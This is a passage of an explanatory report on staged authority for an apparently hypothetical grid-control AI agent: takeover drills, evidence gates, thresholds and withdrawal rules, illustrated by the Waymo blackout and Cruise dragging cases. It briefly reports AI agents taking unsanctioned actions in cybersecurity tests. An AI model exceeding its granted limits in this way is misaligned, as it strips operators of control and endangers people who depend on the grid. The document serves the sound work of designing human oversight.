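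Engineers can test failure detection by stopping the agent's program, freezing it so that it repeats its last output, feeding it measurements that never change, or cutting the power to its server. The other three steps of a takeover need 9 minutes, so the alarm has to reach a dispatcher within 3 minutes. The engineers should also check that unplugging the gateway sets off an alarm.

### Why requests for help arrive together

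A prompt alarm is of little use if the people who must respond are already busy. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

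Waymo (2026) said in a filing to its regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, though ordinary traffic caused some of those stops. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service.

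Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, with reports peaking between 6 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who had about 40% more calls than usual that day, phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a hearing in January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Some taxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that remote workers may struggle to clear such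 a jam if they treat each car separately.

Suppose 800 cars each need a one-minute check every 100 minutes (these figures are illustrative, not Waymo's). That makes 8 checks a minute, which keep 8 people busy. If a power cut means each car needs a check every 10 minutes, the checks require 80 people, and a backlog can form quickly if fewer are available.

Suppose 20 people are on duty, more than twice the normal need. They can complete 20 checks a minute, so checking all 800 cars takes 40 minutes. In each 40-minute cycle, a car spends 9 minutes driving, 30 waiting and 1 being checked, so about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. This happens even though the cars and staff are performing as well as before. For comparison, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February, for a fleet of 3,000.

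The invented operator could face the same problem, because the conditions that end the agent's authority also make the dispatchers busy. Suppose a storm warning withdraws the agent just as six lines overload. Two dispatchers who each need 10 minutes per line will clear four lines by minute 20 and the last two by minute 30, which is 10 minutes too late. With two dispatchers on duty, the agent should never be handling more than four overloads at once. The operator could also withdraw the agent in stages before a storm arrives.

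Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks in the conditions that prompted them. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without those checks, but the total doesn't show how many crossings relied on a remote worker's answer.

Under rules the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), autonomous vehicle companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

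The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions before approving a larger service area in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A description is weaker evidence than a timed exercise. San Francisco's agencies want companies to test their emergency plans with the city, and they want the requirements to grow with the fleet. The engineer Philip Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), calling on regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

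### The withdrawal drill

The grid operator can get such proof from a drill in which a supervisor withdraws the agent without warning and times the recovery. With a warning, dispatchers could update their understanding of the grid's state beforehand, and the drill would not test that step, which is the one most likely to fail. The supervisor should run the drill on the live grid only on quiet days, when every line has spare capacity, and use a simulator for dangerous cases. Here is one possible schedule, with illustrative figures.

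| Drill | Where | How often for each dispatcher | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops on a quiet day | Live grid | Monthly | The dispatcher notices within 3 minutes and runs the rest of the shift without breaking a limit |
| The agent makes a mistake in minute 8 of an overload, then stops | Simulator | Quarterly | Every line is within its limits 12 minutes after the mistake |
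| A storm warning withdraws the agent during four overloads | Simulator, with the smallest permitted shift | Quarterly | The dispatchers clear all four within 20 minutes |
| The agent freezes and its alarm fails | Simulator | Twice a year | The dispatcher discovers the failure from line measurements and still finishes within 12 minutes |

No study establishes the right interval between drills. The Polish doctors' results declined within three months of the software's arrival, which is weak evidence but still a reason not to wait a year. The schedule applies to each dispatcher because drills scheduled for the control room as a whole could keep falling on the same experienced shift. A-CPES also requires takeover drills, but it doesn't specify how often to hold them or how quickly staff must take over.

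Dispatchers also need ordinary practice between drills. Bainbridge suggested letting people run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impractical. The invented operator could leave one overload in five to its dispatchers. It could also have them write down their own remedy before they see the agent's, since people who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment did better than those who asked for answers. This practice takes time, which the managers should subtract from the savings they expect. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

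The simulated faults should vary, and some should be new to the staff, because a dispatcher who has memorised the responses to four known failures may not know how to handle a fifth. Staff cannot rehearse faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong.

Even twenty passes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The time each drill takes is more informative. If a dispatcher's last four drills took 8, 9, 10 and 11 minutes, the trend suggests that a failure is coming, even though all four were passes.

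### When people are too slow

The person in the loop can have no real control, or be too slow to make a difference, as in the 90-second Iberian cascade. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than people and weighs more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The person monitoring it can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

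The operator can find out which failures dispatchers make a difference in by running each simulated failure twice, once with dispatchers responding and once with nobody responding. If the result is the same, the dispatchers are not a safeguard against that failure, and the approval document shouldn't list them as one.

If people cannot take over in time, an automatic fallback has to. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the process should not be built. By the same reasoning, the agent should not have authority over any action whose failure neither people nor automatic equipment can contain.

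Automatic equipment can also act when people respond too late. A remedial action scheme could disconnect a chosen generator if line A were still overloaded at minute 18. This is crude and expensive, but it works even if nobody in the control room has noticed the overload, and engineers can put it through the wrong-action test like any other scheme. They should also check that it doesn't use the maintenance records or any other data that might have misled the agent.

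Stopping and waiting is not always a safe fallback. An overloaded power line keeps heating up while the agent waits for instructions. Waiting was a cautious choice for a single Waymo taxi at a junction where the traffic lights were out, but many taxis waiting at once blocked streets. The operator therefore needs to test the fallback by withdrawing every copy of the agent in the region at the same time.

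## Deciding when to extend authority and when to withdraw it

The operator can use gates to turn test scores, the field record, estimates of λ and drill times into a decision. A *gate* is a point at which someone must show specified evidence before the operator extends the agent's authority.

### Writing the gate

A usable gate fits on a page or two. It describes the exact authority the managers want, the operating envelope, and the versions of the model, tools and memory that the engineers tested. It lists each signal with its threshold, the people who decide, and the date the grant lapses unless they renew it. The operator has to set the thresholds before anyone sees the results, because managers who have waited a year will find reasons to accept 1 in 80 when the threshold was 1 in 100.

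Every signal has to pass on its own, because a combined score would let a good record on ordinary days make up for failed takeover drills.

Each piece of evidence also needs a label for where it came from. Zhao and colleagues use grades from E0, an untested concept, to E4, a controlled comparison in live service that measures both recovery and adverse effects. A grade applies only to the component that was tested, so if the agent's data feeds have run live for years but engineers have checked its plans only offline, the plans get the offline grade. Of the 22 systems in the survey, only two could make changes by themselves, and neither had E4 evidence. An operator that required E4 evidence before granting any authority would never grant it, because only a system with live authority can produce that evidence. The operator can instead grant limited authority first and require E4 evidence before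 extending it.

### From tolerable loss to a threshold

Suppose the agent acts n times a year, a harmful act costs C on average, and the operator can tolerate a yearly loss of L. The highest acceptable rate of harmful acts is then

p = L / (n × C)

Suppose the operator can accept losses of €150,000 a year (L), the agent acts 730 times a year, and each harmful act costs €20,000 (C). The operator can then tolerate 7.5 harmful acts a year, or about 1 in 100. The same calculation works for a rare condition. Suppose the agent acts 20 times a year on very hot days, when a harmful act costs €100,000, and the operator sets aside €15,000 a year for those losses. The limit is then 1 in 133, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 400 simulated acts on such days with none harmful.

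Other thresholds follow from these. At 1 harmful act in 100, dispatchers will have to correct about seven mistakes a year. If the operator can accept losing a line to a late takeover once every two years, at most 7% of takeovers may come too late. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 43 successful drills in a row. If each initial failure now leads to 1.43 failures in total (λ = 0.30) and the operator will accept 1.5, λ may rise to 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33.

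The formula works only if C has a stable average. Blackout costs have such a heavy tail that nobody can estimate their average well, and even if someone could, the tolerable rate would be too low to demonstrate. An action therefore has to pass the wrong-action test before it reaches a gate.

| Signal | What it shows | Where the threshold comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-act rate, as a 95% upper bound | How often the agent does harm in ordinary use | Tolerable loss, divided by acts a year times cost per harmful act | Many easy acts dilute the rate, and the agent's own team may decide what counts as harm |
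| Performance in rare conditions | Whether the ordinary record carries over | The same sum, using the acts and costs in that condition | Testers choose the conditions, and simulators may be least accurate there |
| Compliance during the whole action | Whether a safe final state hides an unsafe step | The load each line can carry, and for how long, without damage | Readings taken every few minutes miss short breaches |
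| Correct refusal outside the envelope | Whether the agent stops when it should | Tolerable unauthorised acts, divided by the number of such situations times the share the gateway misses | An agent that always refuses gets full marks |
| Change in λ | Whether failures now spread further | The largest tolerable average cascade, T, gives λ = 1 − 1/T | A mild season or a high simulator cut-off lowers the estimate |
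| Joint-failure tests | Whether errors by several systems add up | Spare capacity on shared lines, divided by the size of one mistaken act | A neighbour changes its model after the test |
| Takeover drills | Whether people can contain a mistake | Tolerable failed takeovers, divided by expected mistakes | Managers schedule drills for the best shift |
| Near misses | Trouble that has not yet done harm | Tolerable harmful acts, times the usual number of near misses for each | A falling count may mean that staff have stopped reporting |

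Testers should test refusal separately because agents sometimes exceed their limits. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*. Testers should also count needless refusals, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass.

Near-miss counts are the easiest signal to distort. California used to make companies testing driverless cars report every time a car left autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped this requirement because the counts mixed precautionary interventions with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Such counts also discourage caution, since a test driver who takes over early makes the company look worse. Companies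 must now report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The grid operator could also count measurable events, such as a line coming within 20 MW of its short-term limit.

### One gate for the invented agent

The managers ask that the agent be allowed to change generator output without approval, day and night, within the first operating envelope. All figures here are illustrative. Over the past year, 730 of the agent's proposals fell inside that envelope, and engineers scored all of them, including those the dispatchers rejected.

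| Signal | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-act rate | At most 1 in 100 | 1 harmful proposal in 730, so an upper bound of 1 in 154 | Pass |
| Very hot days | At most 1 in 133 | None in 600 simulated acts, so an upper bound of 1 in 200 | Pass |
| Whole action | No step beyond a line's rating | No breaches in 730 simulated runs | Pass |
| Refusal outside the envelope | At most 1 wrong request in 210 | 2 in 1,500, so an upper bound of 1 in 238. It acted in 94% of cases inside the envelope | Pass |
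| λ | At most 0.33 | 0.31, with a range of 0.30 to 0.32 | Pass |
| Joint failure | At most 200 MW from all copies together | Three copies in the region, 150 MW | Pass |
| Takeover drills by day | At most 7% late | None late in 48, so an upper bound of 6% | Pass |
| Takeover drills by night | At most 7% late | 3 late in 24, so an upper bound of 29% | **Fail** |
| Near misses | At most 70 a year | 31 | Pass |

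The refusal threshold is based on the assumptions that about 14,000 proposals a year fall outside the envelope, that the gateway misses 1 wrong request in 1,000, and that one unauthorised act every 15 years is tolerable. If the agent and the gateway tend to fail on the same cases, the threshold is too lenient.

Only one dispatcher works at night, and diagnosis took longer when the phone rang. If the managers had pooled the drills, they could have reported that 3 of 72, or 4%, were late, which looks well below 7%.

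The panel approves a narrower grant. The agent may act alone from 6 a.m. to 9:45 p.m. while two dispatchers are on duty. It must stop 15 minutes before the night shift starts at 10 p.m., because the night dispatcher would have to correct any mistake it made just before the shift change. At night it continues to propose changes for approval. The grant expires after six months.

Limiting the system's authority to certain hours also leaves less evidence to support granting it. About 500 of the 730 proposals, including the harmful one, came during the permitted hours, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful proposals rises to 1 in 105. That still passes, but it would have failed with one more harmful proposal in those hours.

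The panel could separate day from night only because the plan for the gate included that split from the start. Managers who divide the results into subgroups afterwards will usually find one that passes. If 20 subgroups each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

Shortening the agent's hours helps only when the problem has a boundary that the gateway can enforce, such as the time of day. If the agent had failed the refusal test, the right decision would have been to withhold authority, since tighter limits are little use with an agent that doesn't stop at them.

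### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California extends authority to driverless cars in stages. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, the California DMV requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Companies must also describe a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules don't change.

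The 50,000-mile requirement is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance of completing the requirement without an injury crash. The requirement does make a company operate throughout the conditions it wants to work in, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

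The rules define more clearly what a permit covers. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to apply again before it adds an area, a type of road or new operating hours, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog. The company normally has to test for another 25,000 miles first. The department can also restrict a permit by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver in the car again.

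Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed every stage by August 2023 and could charge for rides in cars without a safety driver. A week after the Commission's latest approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, until the agency had finished investigating, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

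On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and it began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The car was already moving again by the time remote staff connected.

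The next day, Cruise showed the DMV a video that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, according to its suspension order (California DMV, 2023). On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It set no end date but left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). So the department reduced Cruise's authority twice, first before it had any findings and then by sending Cruise back to an earlier stage.

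The scheme missed a good deal:

- **The fallback caused harm.** Pulling over was supposed to make the car safer after a crash. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a count of faults would have missed the problem. Koopman's shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), points out that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging.
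- **The first restriction cut numbers only.** Halving the fleet halved the exposure, but every remaining car would still have pulled over in the same way.
- **The regulator depended on the company's evidence.** It did not receive the full video until ten days after the meeting.
- **Two regulators were moving in different directions.** The Commission expanded Cruise's service a week before the DMV cut it back. San Francisco had asked the Commission to require cars to meet safety requirements before expanding, according to San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

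The 2026 rules address some of this, with quarterly reports and explicit powers to ask for data. They also require a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but they set no minimum for the time after it. A recorder could therefore meet the rules and still miss what happened in the Cruise case, where the car started dragging the pedestrian about two seconds after impact.

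The grid agent's equivalent of pulling over is making a second generator change to correct an unexpected result. The envelope prevents a hasty second change by making the agent wait 15 minutes, and the gate should test what the agent asks for during that wait. The gateway should send its own records straight to the reviewers so that nobody can remove anything from them first.

### The protocol for satellite-image agents

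In October 2026, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, proposed gates for agents that turn satellite images into maps for disaster response, such as maps of flooded streets. An agent moves up one step at a time and drops back if it fails:

1. It answers benchmark tasks five times each, including some that the images can't answer, perhaps because cloud covers the area.
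2. It repeats past emergencies from archives, and reviewers compare its maps with those that analysts delivered.
3. It works in shadow mode during live emergencies.
4. Its maps enter the normal quality checks, and staff record how many they reject.
5. It handles low-consequence tasks alone, and loses that authority on any drift in performance.

The unanswerable tasks are the best idea here. Angelidis and colleagues re-examined twelve published benchmarks and found that only three included such tasks and only one repeated its runs. In one of the three, the model that did best on solvable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, rejected 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Accuracy did not significantly predict correct refusal in any of the three. With only 8 to 11 models in each comparison, a moderate link could have gone undetected, but an operator still can't assume that a more capable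 agent will stop when it should.

No agent has formally passed even the first gate, and Angelidis and colleagues consider only assistive roles justified for now. They leave the emergency services to set the thresholds. California, by contrast, sets firm numbers, but they measure little. A rule that demotes an agent for "any drift" also needs to define drift. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a steady agent has a 93% chance of being demoted within a year.

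Angelidis and colleagues think a refusal also does less harm than an error in mapping, because a declined request causes a delay of minutes while a confident wrong map can lead to deaths. But an agent that gives up in minute 8 of an overload has used time the dispatcher needed, so the grid operator should record how early each refusal comes.

### Withdrawing authority

The operator should write the rules for withdrawing authority when it grants that authority, before anyone has a decision to defend. Authority should be easy to reduce and hard to restore. Any dispatcher can require the agent to get approval for its actions again without giving a reason, and the gateway can do so automatically. Only the panel that granted the authority can restore it, and managers whose budgets benefit take no part in the decision.

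| Trigger | Immediate response | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher has doubts | Approval of every act for the rest of the shift | The shift supervisor's review |
| One harmful act | The limit falls from 50 MW to 25 MW | An explanation that the panel accepts |
| Two harmful acts within a month | Approval of every act | A new gate |
| A line disconnects unexpectedly within 15 minutes of an act | Approval of every act, for all copies in the region | The panel and the reliability coordinator |
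| An act outside the envelope reaches the grid | The gateway cuts the agent off | A repaired gateway and a new gate |
| A late takeover in a drill | Approval of every act on that dispatcher's shifts | Repeat drills |
| An unrecorded change to the model, tools or memory | Approval of every act | The tests for that change |

The second and third rows follow from the threshold. If an agent acts 40 times a month and each act has exactly a 1% chance of doing harm, it has a 33% chance of at least one harmful act in any month and a 6% chance of two or more. Full withdrawal after every harmful act would suspend an acceptable agent about every three months. Withdrawal only after two harmful acts in the same month would suspend it about every 16 months.

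These responses come before any investigation because a needless withdrawal costs little. The agent would have acted about 20 times during a two-week investigation. If each act saves €1,000, going back to approval costs at most €20,000. If a hidden fault would cost €500,000 in that time, withdrawing is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 4%. California's immediate restrictions also take effect before any hearing. A company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

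Withdrawing the agent's authority may itself be dangerous, for example in a storm with four overloads under way. In that case, the gateway should let dispatchers take over the lines one at a time, unless the agent is making things worse.

### When the agent changes without a change request

A-CPES requires revalidation when an agent's memory or tools change. The operator can match the tests to the change so that revalidation doesn't take months after a small one.

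| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model | Replays, rare conditions, whole-action compliance, refusals, λ and joint-failure tests |
| Tool or data source | Tests with late, missing and wrong data, plus whole-action compliance and refusals |
| Memory | A fixed set of cases, compared with the earlier answers |
| Gateway rules or the grid itself | The wrong-action test and λ |
| Staffing or control-room displays | Takeover drills |

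An agent's memory is hard to approve because it changes with use. The operator can run the live agent on an approved copy of its memory, store new entries separately, and test them before each monthly update.

All of this depends on knowing that something has changed. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy for utilities, describes how a vendor can switch on a feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, or an employee can connect an approved tool to new data. A model update can alter the recommendation an operator sees. Any of these changes can happen without going through the utility's change process. A NERC standard, CIP-010, requires North American utilities to keep a baseline of their critical systems' configuration, but a vendor's update can change an AI tool's behaviour without altering that baseline. Some AI tools fall outside the standard.

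California's rules have a similar gap. A company must seek approval to add a new make of car, but new driving software isn't on the list of changes that need approval. The department expects companies to keep refining their safety cases, which is a weaker check than approval beforehand.

The operator can require the vendor by contract to keep the tested version available and announce every change. It can also test the agent on the same 60 cases every night. If an update alters the agent's behaviour in 5% of situations, and the cases are representative, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer changes. Because a language model's answers vary even without an update, engineers should first run each case many times to learn how much its answers normally vary. Running an open-weight model on the operator's own computers avoids unannounced model updates, though the agent's tools and data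 can still change.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply to infrastructure. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later. It postponed the rules for the category that includes critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. For AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

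Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* says the infrastructure category covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Financial trading, air traffic control and supply chains are not on that list, though other rules may apply to them. Even in a listed sector, a system counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it as a "safety component" and it meets further conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which draws on the European Commission's draft guidelines.

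The invented agent could be classified either way. Its managers bought it to reduce congestion costs, but it does so by relieving overloaded lines, which also protects the grid. An operator in the EU would be wise to prepare for the high-risk duties, and the delay did not change what they require.

In the United States, NIST had set no requirements when it announced its critical-infrastructure profile in April. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley lists needs the profile should address, including deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of all at once). Sheh and Stanley also ask operators to report gaps in existing guidance. Neither the Act nor the note gives a numerical threshold for a gate, so the operator has to derive its own.

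### The cost of waiting

Delaying an AI system's authority carries risk, because human dispatchers keep making mistakes in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study of driverless cars, compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of the futures modelled, partly because the cars would replace worse drivers sooner and improve with use.

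The argument is sound when harm rises in proportion to the number of errors, which is roughly true of car crashes. In a tightly coupled grid, the argument can fail even if the agent makes fewer errors than people do, because a small rise in λ can cancel the gain. If the agent makes 10% fewer errors, a rise in λ from 0.30 to 0.37 is enough to do this, and the operator could easily miss that rise in a year of outage records.

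An average can also hide situations in which people do much better than the AI system. According to the technical report that Cruise commissioned, an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Better average driving would not have helped the woman under the car. Where the effects of one bad response can spread across a region, a few such situations may outweigh many small improvements. Learning from use is also riskier when a mistake may cause a blackout.

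The argument is much stronger for actions that pass the wrong-action test, because each mistake stays small and harm rises roughly with the number of errors. Refusing authority for those actions until the agent is nearly perfect would waste money, and it could be dangerous where dispatchers regularly approve actions too late. This favours granting narrow authority early over waiting to grant broad authority.

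The cost of waiting to extend the agent's authority to nights depends on how many of its proposals dispatchers approve in time. The hypothetical agent still proposes about 230 qualifying changes a year at night. If dispatchers approve nine in ten of them in time, letting it act without approval only during the day loses the savings from the other 23, or about €23,000 a year. Hiring a second night dispatcher would cost more than that, so the panel should wait and improve the drills. If approval came too late for most of the 230, the loss could approach €230,000, and the second dispatcher might be worth hiring.
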